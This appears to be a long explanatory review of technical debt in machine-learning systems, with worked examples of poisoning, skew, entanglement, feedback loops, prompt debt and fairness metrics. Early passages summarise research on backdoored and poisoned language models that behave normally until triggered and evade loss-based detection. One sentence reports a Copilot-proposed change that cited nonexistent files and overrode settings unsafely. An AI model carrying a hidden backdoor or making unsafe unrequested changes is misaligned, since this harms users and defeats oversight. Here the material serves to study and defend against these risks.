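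The damage that bad data does to a model's general quality depends on its share of the training data, so adding clean data can dilute this damage without diluting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed Δ ≈ C × ε^a, with C and a fitted to the data. Under standard smoothness assumptions, a would be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut Δ to a quarter. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training.

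Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors*, poisoned models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, the training loss, a running measure of a model's errors, gave no warning. A stability index would not detect a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. A team can instead test its provenance records by picking a hundred training items at random and trying to find each one's source, date and later changes. If it can't find these, it also can't remove a suspect source and retrain the model.

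Records of where training data came from need to distinguish reader comments from the pages they appear on. A comment under a newspaper article comes from the newspaper's address, so a record of the page alone will show a respectable source. For companies that only fine-tune a model, outside contractors may be a larger worry. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied this route less.

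In their 2026 review, Tukur and colleagues list poisoning as a safety concern and connect it to biased algorithms, correction cascades and entanglement, but they leave out data debt. They connect data debt instead to a security concern about data integrity, which covers manipulated data. Readers who start from the poisoning entry therefore need to add the lack of data provenance to its connections themselves.

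### Pipeline jungles and training-serving skew

A pipeline jungle begins when a developer who needs one more transformation adds a script at the end of the pipeline. This is a reasonable decision, because changing the older scripts would take longer and might break something. A team can also inherit a jungle. Arpteg and colleagues describe a project that valued property for Swedish banks and ran for more than ten years. Its four developers started with a large collection of old pipeline scripts on assorted systems.

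The harm often comes from the order of the steps. Suppose a pipeline receives payments of £10, £20, £30 and £940, plus one whose amount is missing. One script replaces missing amounts with the average, and another removes amounts above £500 as errors. If the replacement comes first, the missing amount becomes £250, which stays in the data after the £940 is removed. If the removal comes first, the missing amount becomes £20. Both scripts work as intended, so each would pass a test on its own.

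Such differences are especially damaging when the system prepares data one way for training and another way for live predictions, a problem engineers call training-serving skew. In an example from Tukur and colleagues, a computer-vision team keeps adding image transformations until dozens of conditional steps are spread across several scripts. The training steps no longer match those in the live system, and the model recognises fewer objects in real images.

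Bogner and colleagues found training-serving skew in six of the 21 studies they reviewed, more than any other antipattern. They use the term for any substantial gap between a model's accuracy in training and in production, including gaps caused by unrepresentative training data. A narrower meaning, in which the training and production programs calculate the same quantity differently, is more useful for repairs because collecting more data will not fix that mismatch.

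Suppose the bank's fraud model uses the number of purchases a customer made "in the past day". For training, a program counts purchases since midnight. The live system, written by another team, counts purchases in the previous 24 hours. A customer who bought six things yesterday evening and a coffee at eight this morning has one purchase by the first method and seven by the second. Seven purchases so early in the day were rare in the training data, so the model may flag the coffee.

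The best check for skew is to save some live payments in raw form, along with the values the model received, then run the same payments through the training program and compare the results with the saved values row by row. Any difference beyond rounding is skew. A stability index that compares this week with last week would not detect it, because the two programs have disagreed since the model's first day in service. Bogner and colleagues use "data drift" for a gap that opens slowly, and the date when the errors began can help distinguish drift from skew.

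Other signs of a pipeline jungle include several scripts that calculate the same quantity, or a script order that only one employee knows. To find out how serious the problem is, a team can rebuild an old model's training set from the raw data and compare it with a saved copy. It can also switch off one step at a time in a test copy of the pipeline. If the output doesn't change, the step is probably unnecessary, but if an apparently unrelated field changes, that field has a hidden dependence on the step.

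This exercise may also uncover a data leak, in which information reserved for testing gets into training. For example, if the script that fills in missing amounts calculates its average from all the records, including the test records, the model's test score will be slightly too high.

### Scattered use of machine-learning libraries

A system can end up with two toolkits because somebody copied an old script to save time, as in the photo-sorting example. Tukur and colleagues also mention systems that mix old and new versions of TensorFlow, or whose components use different versions of the numerical library NumPy.

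Two toolkits can represent the same data differently. PyTorch usually stores a colour picture as three separate grids, one each for red, green and blue, while TensorFlow by default keeps the three colour values of each pixel together. Both arrangements contain the same number of values, so a programmer can mistakenly convert one to the other by changing only the stated dimensions, without moving the values. This scrambles the picture, but its shape is valid and the model will still produce an answer.

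A more common result is a crash, which is easy to notice. Tukur and colleagues also connect this debt to delayed security updates, because a team must repair the same flaw in several places and may miss one. Using two toolkits is not always a mistake, but it becomes a debt when somebody has to maintain conversions between them or keep supporting an old version for one component.

The signs are conversion functions throughout the code and results that differ between a developer's computer and the live system. A team can list which component uses which library and version, then run the same inputs through both environments and compare the outputs at each stage. The first stage where the outputs differ by more than small rounding differences is the place to look.

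### Unneeded dependencies

A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run. An unneeded dependency stays installed after the program stops using it, usually because removing it takes time and might break something. Each package may also bring in others. In Tukur and colleagues' example, a company replaces a data preparation toolkit but leaves the old one on its live system. Months later, a security scanner finds a critical flaw in the old toolkit, and the company has to make an emergency repair to software it doesn't use.

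An accidental flaw in an unused package is often out of an attacker's reach because no part of the program loads the code, so the danger may be small. The company still has to spend time investigating the flaw, and that time is interest on the debt. Tukur and colleagues write that unused packages can serve as a backdoor for malicious activity. This is more likely when an attacker has deliberately altered a package, since some packages can run code during installation.

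To find unneeded packages, a team can compare the installed packages with those the system loads during both routine work and rare jobs, such as annual reports and recovery after a failure. Searching the code alone may miss packages that the program selects by name while it is running. The team can then remove the packages that seem unused from a test copy of the system and run everything again.

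Removing unused dependencies would limit some attacks on the software supply chain, the outside packages and models that a company builds on. Suppose a company has an image-processing package on 40 servers, but only ten of them use it, and all 40 install new versions automatically. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a malicious version, it will reach all 40 servers. If the company had removed the package from the servers that don't use it, the malicious version would reach only ten.

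The harm might fall by less than three-quarters, however. If the malicious code steals a password that all the servers share, one infected server is enough to expose the rest. The ten servers that need the package would also remain exposed unless the company kept them on a version somebody had checked.

Trained models can carry the same risk. Arpteg and colleagues point out that developers who reuse a model trained elsewhere take on a dependency that may change independently of their own system. *SilentCall* studied backdoors in openly available models that can issue commands to other programs. Deleting unused packages does not protect a company that downloads a backdoored model, because the company intends to use the model.

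## Debts in model code and in the links between models

The model and code class has ten types of debt. Four concern links: entanglement among a model's inputs, correction cascades between models, undeclared consumers of a model's output, and hidden feedback loops between a model and its future data. The other six are faults in the code itself, such as glue code and duplicated model code.

Tukur and colleagues cite the 2015 Google paper as a source for all four debts in the links between models, and the support for these debts still consists mainly of explanations of how they work. Researchers have done more to measure faults in the code, mostly by collecting comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts.

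### Entanglement

Training sets how much each input influences a prediction, and the best setting for one input depends on what information the others provide. Changing one input can therefore change how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose the delivery firm's model estimates road temperature as a weighted sum of readings from three feeds, A, B and C, whose errors are independent. Training makes the weights roughly proportional to 1/variance, where variance is a feed's average squared error. All three feeds start with a variance of 4, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Then the owner of feed A installs better sensors, and A's variance falls to 1. After retraining, the weights are in the ratio 1 : ¼ : ¼, so A's weight rises to 2/3 and the weights of B and C halve to 1/6 each, even though those two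 feeds haven't changed.

The new estimate is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.67 instead of 1.33, but it also depends more on A. If a fault makes A read three degrees too high, the estimate now rises by two degrees instead of one. The firm's old tests of how a faulty feed affects the model no longer apply, and the work of repeating them after every such change is the interest on this debt. The same thing can happen when developers change a learning setting or how they select training examples.

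Letting in inputs that a model barely needs is more often the shortcut than entanglement itself, which every model with several inputs has to some degree. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a product database that moves to a new numbering scheme. To ease the transition, the developers leave both the old and new numbers in the model, which keeps using the old ones for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products get worse. A team can find such inputs by retraining the model with one input left out at a time. If the predictions are just as good without an input, the team can remove it.

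Dividing the work among several models does not always help, because improving one model can make the combined result worse. An ensemble combines the outputs of separate models, and it works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. Model 1 is wrong on cases 1, 2 and 3, model 2 on cases 4, 5 and 6, and model 3 on cases 7, 8 and 9. Each is right 70% of the time, but no two are wrong on the same case, so the majority is right on all ten. The developers then improve model 3 to 80% accuracy, and it now fails only on cases 1 and 4. But model 1 is also wrong on case 1 and model 2 on case 4, so the accuracy of the vote falls from 100% to 80%.

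Tukur and colleagues also use "entanglement" for a problem that is easier to fix. In their example, several models take their inputs from one large script, so changing any part of it means checking every model. Splitting the script would reduce that work, but the inputs within each model would still affect one another's weights.

### Correction cascades

A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one. The quick way is to train a small second model that takes the first model's prediction and learns to adjust it.

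Suppose the delivery firm has a model of journey times in its home city and opens a branch in another city. The base model predicts 30 minutes for a typical journey there, but the journey takes 25, so the second model learns to subtract five minutes. Later, the base model's developers add data on traffic lights, and the base model's prediction for the same journey falls to 26 minutes.

| | Base prediction | Correction | Final prediction | Actual time |
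|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 30 | −5 | 25 | 25 |
| After the improvement | 26 | −5 | 21 | 25 |

The base model's error has fallen from five minutes to one, but the final error has risen from zero to four. Retraining the second model would fix this. But if a third model adjusts the second one's predictions for evening journeys, the firm has to retrain the third model after the second before it can release the improvement. Sculley and colleagues call the result an improvement deadlock, because making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

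They suggest either giving the base model an input that identifies the city, so that one model learns both cases, or building a separate model for the new city. Until the firm does one of these, it should run each new base model with the existing corrections on recorded journeys before release, because testing the base model alone would have shown only the improvement.

Tukur and colleagues define the term more widely, as any fix to a model that causes a fault elsewhere. In their example, developers change the threshold of a model that predicts which customers will leave, so that it misses fewer of them. Marketing software uses the same threshold to divide customers into groups, so after the change its promotions go to the wrong people. No second model has learned to correct the first, so retraining would not help. If the developers didn't know that the marketing software used their threshold,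 it is more useful to list the debt as an undeclared consumer.

### Undeclared consumers

An undeclared consumer is a program or department that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Engineers working to a deadline take the most convenient signal they can find, and a model's predictions are often stored in a shared file or log.

Suppose a company's model scores customer messages from 0 (angry) to 100 (pleased), and support staff answer messages scoring below 40 first. Marketing copies the scores from a log and reports every message above 60 as coming from a satisfied customer. A new version of the model ranks messages in the same order but scores each one ten points lower. Its developers tell support staff to lower their cutoff to 30, but nobody tells marketing, so its next report shows a fall in satisfaction that didn't happen.

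The debt also makes the developers' work harder once they suspect such users exist, because any change, even an improvement, might damage something they can't see. Private information can also leak to these users if the output is sensitive, such as a prediction about someone's health. Access rules for model outputs prevent new cases. To find existing ones, a team can list every account that has read the predictions over a period long enough to include quarterly and annual reports. The team also has to trace copies, since an access log records the program that copied a file but not the people who read the copy.

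Sculley and colleagues treat entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers as ways a model erodes the boundaries between components. Tukur and colleagues instead count boundary erosion as a separate architectural debt.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop forms when a model's output changes the data from which it later learns. Imagine a recommender, a program that chooses what to show people, with only two articles, A and B, which readers like equally. In each round, it shows the articles in proportion to the squares of their shares of the previous round's clicks. Squaring stands for any method that favours popular articles more than proportionally. Readers click on the same fraction of the times they see either article, so if A's share of the clicks is s,

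next share = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

Suppose A gets 55 of the first 100 clicks. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of clicks | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |

Each round squares the ratio of A's clicks to B's, so it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, 2.2, 5.0 and then 24.8. If the recommender showed the articles in proportion to their clicks, the ratio would stay at 1.2 on average.

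The loop can even favour the worse article. If readers click on B 11% of the times they see it and on A only 10%, A's share still grows from 55% to about 58%, 63%, 72% and 86% over four rounds. An accuracy check would not reveal the problem, because the recommender correctly predicts that A will get most of the clicks.

Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. Suppose the recommender in the toy example picks an article at random for 10% of displays. If the team keeps learning from all the clicks, A's share levels off at about 95%, which is hardly an improvement. If the team learns only from clicks on the random displays, the two articles come out about equal, but the model learns from only a tenth of the data.

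Sculley and colleagues would call this loop "direct", because the model selects its own future training data. They call a loop "hidden" only when two systems influence each other through the outside world. One model might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so improving either changes what visitors click on and therefore what the other learns. The systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades. Tukur and colleagues use "hidden feedback loops" for both kinds, and their main example, a recommender that narrows the range of articles each reader sees, is a direct loop.

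A team can find a direct loop in its own records by comparing what the model showed with what entered the next training set. To find a loop through another system, the team has to know that the system exists, then hold one model fixed for some visitors while the other changes. Loops are harder to notice when developers rarely update their models, because the effect builds up over months.

### Six debts in the code

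Tukur and colleagues acknowledge that these six debts also occur in ordinary software. The debts are common in AI systems partly because developers try many models before choosing one, and code written for a trial often stays in the system.

**Glue code** connects components that were not designed to work together. If four models each need a separate converter for each of five programs, the team maintains 20 converters. With a common format, it needs only nine, one for each model and program. Glue code also ties a system to the oddities of a particular package, which makes alternatives harder to try. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. They give these often-repeated figures as a possibility and report no count. A team can estimate its own debt by replacing one package in a test copy and seeing how many files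 have to change.

**Oversized files**, which Tukur and colleagues call "deep god files", combine the code for data preparation, training, testing and prediction. Many begin as notebooks, documents in which a programmer can run pieces of code in any order. A notebook may give the right answer only because its author ran the seventh piece before the third. Running it from top to bottom on a clean machine will expose this.

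**Prototype debt** covers trial code put into service and old experiments left in the live program as unused branches. In one of Tukur and colleagues' examples, a script written to search for good learning settings becomes the regular training program and fails when the volume of data grows. Unused branches are easy to add but hard to test together, since ten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Dead code poses this risk in any automated system, whether or not it contains a learned model.

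**Duplicated model code** arises when programmers copy part of a model instead of sharing it. If two teams copy the same component and make small changes, fixing a fault in one copy leaves it in the other. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Ximenes, Alves and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 26 projects by Tang and colleagues, which found that duplication contributed significantly to debt, especially in configuration and model code. The study's project page, *Technical Debt*, lists a sample of 4.2 million lines of code and 327 code changes that the researchers examined by hand. These changes were refactorings, which rewrite code without changing what the program does. The study therefore describes the debt developers chose to repair, which may differ from the debt they left.

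**Leftover debugging code** can slow a system down and fill its logs, but the greater danger is that it can expose private data. A line that prints each input may have been harmless with invented test data. Once the system is live, the same line could copy patients' symptoms into a log that many employees can read. A team can check for this by sending a made-up name through the live system and searching all the logs for it.

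**Unmanaged mixing of programming languages** makes testing harder and leaves fewer people able to maintain the whole system. It can also change results. Python's standard rounding function turns 2.5 into 2, while Java's turns it into 3, so a team that trains a model in Python and runs it in Java may give it different inputs during training and prediction. Mixing languages for speed is often sensible, but it becomes a debt when nobody checks that the code in each language produces the same values.

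### What studies of code have measured

Most of the numerical evidence concerns self-admitted debt, which developers acknowledge in code comments. In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (2023), Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 without machine learning. They used a program to find comments admitting debt, classified a sample by hand and followed the comments through each project's history. The median percentage of comments admitting debt was twice as high in the machine-learning projects, and these comments also appeared earlier. Code for preparing data and building models was more prone to debt than code for validating or deploying models. The longest-lasting debts tended to come from large changes across many simple files.

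A later study, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026), found a smaller gap. It compared 159 of the machine-learning projects from the earlier study with 159 projects without machine learning and 159 newer projects based on large language models.

| | Language-model projects | Machine-learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
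| Median days to a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days an admission lasts | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

In the 2026 figures, machine-learning projects had 1.27 times the rate of the other projects, compared with twice the rate in Bhatia and colleagues' study. Some of the change may come from how the rates were calculated, because Bhatia and colleagues compared median projects, while the 2026 figures pool all the comments, which gives large projects more influence. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that tools and practices for machine learning have matured.

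The similarity between language-model and machine-learning projects is less certain than their reported rates suggest. The researchers read 377 of the comments that the program had flagged in language-model projects and found that 166 (44%) did not admit debt. Removing the same share of all flagged comments would lower the language-model rate from 3.95% to about 2.2%. The researchers did not report this check for the other two groups, so it is unclear how far those rates would fall.

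The timing results also need care. The researchers looked for language-model projects begun since November 2022 and finished collecting data in early November 2025, about 1,100 days later. Yet they report a median of 1,144 days before the first admission in a file, longer than any such project could have existed. They found that developers removed only 4.2% of the first admissions in each file, and concluded that early shortcuts become almost permanent. If the totals count each admission once, developers removed about 82% of the later ones. Such a large gap could be real, or it could come from how the software matched comments between versions. Reviewing new files carefully is sensible even if these figures are wrong.

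Ximenes and colleagues asked practitioners instead of counting comments. They listed 13 common programming tasks in machine learning, such as handling missing values, and three ways to go wrong with each: leaving it out, doing too little or doing it wrongly. They dropped five combinations that made no sense, which left 34 issues. Nine practitioners from Brazilian organisations rated these on a five-point scale in two sessions of about two hours. The list came down to 30 issues, and the practitioners considered 24 of them highly relevant.

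Fourteen of those 24 highly relevant issues (58%) were in data preparation, which Ximenes and colleagues call the most critical phase. But that phase already accounted for half of the original list, 17 of 34 issues. The list also contained nothing on deployment or monitoring, because the researchers believed those phases don't involve machine-learning code. The study supports the view of Bhatia and colleagues that preparation code deserves attention, but it measures opinions rather than how often each mistake occurs or how much effort it takes to fix.

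### Applications built on language models

Developers who build applications on language models often don't train any models. They send an existing model a prompt (text containing instructions and the material to work on) and pass its answer to a user or another program. Many use an agent framework, software that lets the model call other programs and work through a task in several steps.

Selvanayagam and colleagues proposed three new types of debt for such software. The most common was model dependency debt, in which code waits for somebody else to update a library. Model-stack workarounds make up for missing or faulty features in outside models and tools, and performance optimisation debt is postponed work on making code run faster on particular hardware. The three types accounted for 22.4% of the 143 comments the researchers could classify, or 32 comments. (Their paper also gives a figure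 of 15%, which fits the same 32 comments as a share of all 211 genuine admissions.)

In *PromptDebt* (2025), Aljohani and Do examined projects that call language models and found that prompt debt was the most common type of debt specific to these models. Projects using OpenAI's models had most of the admitted debt, but they also supplied 58% of the comments (197,380 of 340,840), so this result is weak evidence about the quality of those projects.

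Prompt debt often builds up one instruction at a time. Suppose a company's support assistant starts with a prompt of 1,000 tokens. After each complaint, somebody adds an instruction, and within a year the prompt has grown to 3,000. At 100,000 requests a day, the company pays for an extra 200 million tokens daily. Nobody dares to shorten the prompt, because each instruction may affect how the model follows the others, much as one input affects the weights of the rest in an entangled model. Strictly, the interest on this debt is the extra testing that each new instruction requires. The token bill is an operating cost, since the company would pay it even if it never changed the system.

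The ten model and code types cover these findings only in part:

| Debt in language-model software | Example | Nearest type in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Model-stack workaround | A substitute for a tool that a model's supplier does not provide | Glue code |
| Model dependency | Temporary code that must stay until a library changes | Compatibility debt, in the architecture class |
| Performance optimisation | A postponed rewrite for graphics processors | Requirement debt, in the operation class, if the required speed was never settled |
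| Prompt debt | Instructions that nobody can safely shorten | No direct equivalent; test and documentation debt cover parts of it |

The link debts carry over to agent frameworks more easily. If an agent saves notes and reads them in later tasks, a mistaken note can influence its later work and lead to more mistaken notes, creating a feedback loop without retraining. If one agent's answer becomes another's input, changing the first agent's prompt can affect the second much as changing a base model affects the models built on it. These are inferences from the mechanisms. Selvanayagam and colleagues included agent projects in their search, but none of the three new debt types they identified is specific to agents.

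The two studies of language-model software disagree about prompts because they looked at different projects. Of the 159 language-model projects in the 2026 sample, 101 were infrastructure or tools and 58 were applications for end users. Almost a quarter of the debt that the researchers assigned to a stage of development was in pretraining, the original training of a model, which few companies that just use a model do. Someone responsible for a chatbot will probably learn more from *PromptDebt*, while someone who runs models on their own servers will probably learn more from the study by Selvanayagam and colleagues.

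Comments may also miss most of the debt in prompts. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that developers cannot admit debt they cannot see. If nobody has written down what the assistant should do, no answer clearly counts as a failure, and if nobody tests it regularly, a decline goes unnoticed. This is plausible, but debt that nobody has noticed cannot be counted, so the claim that it makes up most prompt debt is unproven. A team can check its own prompt by running a saved set of requests with and without one of the instructions. If it has no saved requests, it can put that missing test first on its list of debts.

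### Code written by AI assistants

A programmer who uses an AI assistant may leave debt in any kind of software, including a payroll program that contains no model. Moreschini and colleagues treat such debt separately from debt in AI systems. If the debt would remain after the learned model was removed from the finished product, it is ordinary software debt, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

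*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on debt from AI-assisted programming, of which 31 are formal research and 73 are blogs, forums, industry reports and similar material. Most describe familiar faults in code, design and documentation, which AI assistants seem to make more common. The review also identifies what it calls fast-integration debt, in which a team adds generated code faster than it can check it. In one example, a change Copilot proposed to a public project referred to files that did not exist and overrode settings unsafely.

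The review cites figures from GitClear, a company that analysed 211 million lines of code written between 2020 and 2024. GitClear found more duplication and more code that programmers soon rewrote, and for the first time copied code exceeded code that programmers had reorganised for reuse. These changes coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but an industry-wide trend cannot separate the assistants' effect from changes in staffing, deadlines or the kinds of software people were writing. The data also end in 2024, so they do not cover the coding agents of 2026. Ehsani and colleagues found no standard benchmark for measuring this debt and no metric designed for it. Teams can reasonably expect more duplication from generated code, but the review gives them no reliable way to predict how much extra maintenance will follow.

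The term "prompt debt" can cause confusion because people use it both for prompts that are part of a running product and for prompts used to generate code. Changing a support assistant's prompt changes the answers customers receive. Losing a prompt that was used to generate code may make the code harder to understand or reproduce, but the product will run as before.

The two subjects overlap when an assistant writes code for an AI system. Suppose the bank's training and live programs count recent purchases differently because an assistant wrote a second counting function instead of reusing the first. The bank then has duplicated model code as well as training-serving skew. The debt list needs one entry for the duplicate function that lists the false fraud alarms as its consequence. The repair is to keep one function and have both programs use it, just as it would be if a person had written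 both. But if the assistant keeps producing duplicates, the team also has to change how it reviews generated code, or it will have to keep making the same repair.

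## Debts in objectives, metrics and tests

A team with well-kept data and tidy code can still build a model that does the wrong thing. Four kinds of debt can lead a team to believe that a system works when it doesn't. Tukur and colleagues put three of them in their algorithm class: algorithm debt, which concerns the objective or method that developers choose; ethical debt, which is neglect of the people a system affects; and overly simplified metrics, which are measures of success that leave out something important. The fourth is test debt, which means tests that are missing, outdated or inadequate.

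### Two meanings of algorithm debt

Tukur and colleagues also call algorithm debt "algorithm inclination" or "human bias" debt. They define it as bias that developers accidentally build into a model through its design, its objective or their choice of inputs. The loan model that minimises total errors at the expense of minority applicants is an example. Another cause is poorly chosen class weights, which set how much each kind of error counts during training. The definition also covers a different problem, over-reliance on familiar algorithms where others would work better, such as a recommender whose outdated algorithm cannot keep up with its users' behaviour.

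*A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) says algorithm debt arises when developers implement algorithmic choices in ways that limit a system's scalability and degrade the model, relative to the system's goals. The definition does not include fairness. The debt takes three forms: wasted computation, methods that cannot handle more data or more machines, and predictions that get worse because of a flaw in the algorithm.

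In one comment in their data, a programmer admits that a piece of code is O(N²) when O(N log N) should be possible. The number of steps in the O(N²) code grows with the square of the number of items, so it takes about a million steps for 1,000 items and 100 million for 10,000. An O(N log N) method would take roughly 10,000 and 133,000 steps. The slow method may be adequate while the programmer is testing it on a small file.

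The two definitions lead an assessor to count different things:

| Problem | Algorithm debt for Tukur and colleagues? | Algorithm debt for Simon and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| A loan objective that misjudges many minority applicants | Yes | Only if fairness was a goal of the system and the developers knowingly put it off |
| A slow method that a programmer has marked for replacement | Only if the programmer chose it out of habit | Yes |
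| Default learning settings that a team kept to meet a deadline | Not by itself | Yes |
| An unsuitable model that a team chose because it knew no other | Yes | Unclear |

The last case is unclear. Simon and colleagues describe algorithm debt as a conscious trade-off, so an inefficiency that developers were unaware of is a performance flaw and not a debt. But they also list inadequate expertise in machine learning as one of nine warning signs of algorithm debt, and developers who don't know that a better method exists cannot consciously give it up.

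Five of the other eight signs concern data. One is a failure to put inputs on a similar scale. Suppose a model estimates a house's price from the most similar houses, measuring similarity by adding up the differences in floor area and number of bedrooms. A difference of 100 square feet then counts for far more than a difference of three bedrooms. Simon and colleagues would call this algorithm debt because the method lacks a needed step, while someone else might blame the data. Similarly, they count unstable inputs as algorithm debt when the algorithm cannot adapt to the change. The delivery firm had both a data problem, because its temperature feed changed without notice, and algorithm debt, because the model could not handle the change. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their nine signs still need validation.

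Simon and colleagues also claim that algorithm debt is widespread. Only seven of the 42 papers they reviewed use the term, but they judged that the other 35 (83%) discuss it implicitly. They looked for inefficiency, poor scalability and degraded models in papers about problems with machine-learning systems, which are likely to mention at least one of these. The 83% therefore reflects the breadth of the definition as much as the frequency of the debt. One author coded the papers and an expert checked the coding, but the study did not measure agreement between independent coders.

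The count in the 2026 review is no clearer. Tukur and colleagues list ten papers under algorithm debt, but this isn't a count of papers reporting biased objectives. The list includes a source they describe as a study of algorithmic debt. But they put a source they describe as a study of bias and fairness under data debt, ethical debt and hidden feedback loops instead.

An assessor can avoid the dispute by writing "biased objective" or "inefficient method" on the debt list instead of "algorithm debt". The more specific label also makes it harder to apply the wrong remedy, such as adjusting class weights to fix a slow search or speeding up the search to fix bias against minority applicants.

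### Choosing a measure of fairness

A team that wants to correct a biased objective has to decide what counts as fair. Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), then researchers at the credit-scoring company FICO, argue in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services* that this decision can become a debt too. They note that many measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible and that replacing one in a live system is expensive, partly because other components depend on it. A lender also has to justify its choice to regulators.

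Suppose 800 people in group X and 200 in group Y apply for loans, and 600 in group X and 100 in group Y would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 700 people. This satisfies equal opportunity, which requires approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. But it violates demographic parity, which requires approving the same share of all applicants in each group, because the model approves 75% of group X and 50% of group Y.

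To approve 70% of each group, the lender would have to refuse 40 people in group X who would repay and approve 40 in group Y who would not. The model would then satisfy demographic parity but approve only 93% of the people in group X who would repay, compared with all of those in group Y. No model can satisfy both measures here unless it is deliberately built to make mistakes. The lender cannot tell from these numbers which measure is right, because group Y's lower repayment rate may result from past unfairness, such as overpriced loans.

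Huang and colleagues suggest setting a tolerable gap between groups instead of requiring perfect equality. They accept that nobody has a general answer to how fair a system must be. The debt arises when a team adopts whichever fairness measure is easiest to calculate and does not record why. If a regulator later asks for a different measure, the team has to reconstruct the original reasoning as well as change the system.

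A fair model can also become unfair even if its objective stays the same. Developers often set the score needed for approval by hand, to maximise accuracy. If the model is retrained and this cutoff stays the same, the refusal rate might change from 30% for both groups to 28% for group X and 40% for group Y, with little effect on overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues propose an automatic alert when the refusal rate for a protected group passes a limit set by an expert.

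Such checks are still necessary if sex or race is removed from the inputs. In a widely used set of German credit records, housing is correlated with sex, so a model that never receives an applicant's sex may still treat men and women differently. To measure that difference, the lender needs to know each applicant's sex, which it may not have on record. Huang and colleagues describe these problems from the point of view of people who build such systems, and do not measure how common or costly they are.

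### Ethical debt

Tukur and colleagues treat ethical debt as broader than a biased objective. It covers neglect of consent, privacy and transparency as well as fairness, and failure to assess a system's likely effects or to record developers' choices between competing values. In their example, an organisation installs face recognition in a public place without analysing the ethical risks. The system later turns out to perform poorly on some demographic groups, and a public outcry follows.

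The missing assessment and the poor performance are separate problems. The assessment is work that somebody skipped, and a team can estimate how long it would take. If testing the system on each demographic group would take two weeks, those two weeks are the principal of the debt. If the organisation installs the system at 50 sites first and then finds a serious fault, it also has to correct or withdraw 50 installations.

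By contrast, the organisation may not know how much work it will take to fix the poor performance. Listing both problems together as "ethical debt" would obscure that the assessment can start immediately. Listing them separately also prevents the common mistake of closing the item once the assessment is finished. A report that documents worse performance for one group completes the missing assessment but does not help the people the system misidentifies.

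### Metrics that hide failures

In the hospital's set of 1,000 scans, the model missed eight of the ten cases but was still 99.2% accurate. A useful model can also have lower accuracy than a useless rule.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. A model finds 40 of them and raises 50 false alarms. It classifies those 40 patients and 9,850 healthy ones correctly, so its accuracy is 98.9%. A rule that calls everyone healthy is correct for 9,900 patients, so its accuracy is 99.0%. By this metric, the hospital should replace the model with the rule, even though the rule would never find an ill patient. The model is not good either, since it misses 60% of the ill patients.

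The ranking is perverse because accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. The hospital can replace this assumption with its own judgement. Let r be the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one missed illness. Then

harm = r × missed illnesses + false alarms

The hospital can also lower the score at which the model raises an alarm. Suppose the model then detects 90 of the 100 ill patients but raises 900 false alarms.

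| | Call everyone healthy | Model | Model with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Harm if r = 1 | 100 | 110 | 910 |
| Harm if r = 100 | 10,000 | 6,050 | 1,900 |

When r is 1, ranking the options by harm gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The model does less harm than the rule when r exceeds 1.25, and the lower threshold does the least harm when r exceeds 17. If the follow-up test is a cheap blood sample and the illness is fatal without treatment, r could easily be in the hundreds. If the follow-up is risky surgery, r could be much lower. Doctors and patients have to supply r because the scans do not contain it.

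The F1 score is a common alternative to accuracy. It combines the share of ill patients that the model finds with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Here F1 is higher at the original threshold whatever the value of r, so a hospital that cared most about missed cases would choose the wrong threshold if it relied on F1. Tukur and colleagues say that accuracy, precision and F1 are not enough by themselves. A model can score well on any of them and still fail on unfamiliar cases, on one group of people or under attack.

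A metric may also fail to predict what happens when people use the system. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google recommend checking for this by giving a small share of users a deliberately weakened model. If the weakened model scores worse on recorded data but users do just as well with it, improving that score is probably a waste of effort. A hospital could not do this to its patients, but it could run both models on old cases with known outcomes and ask doctors which decisions would have changed.

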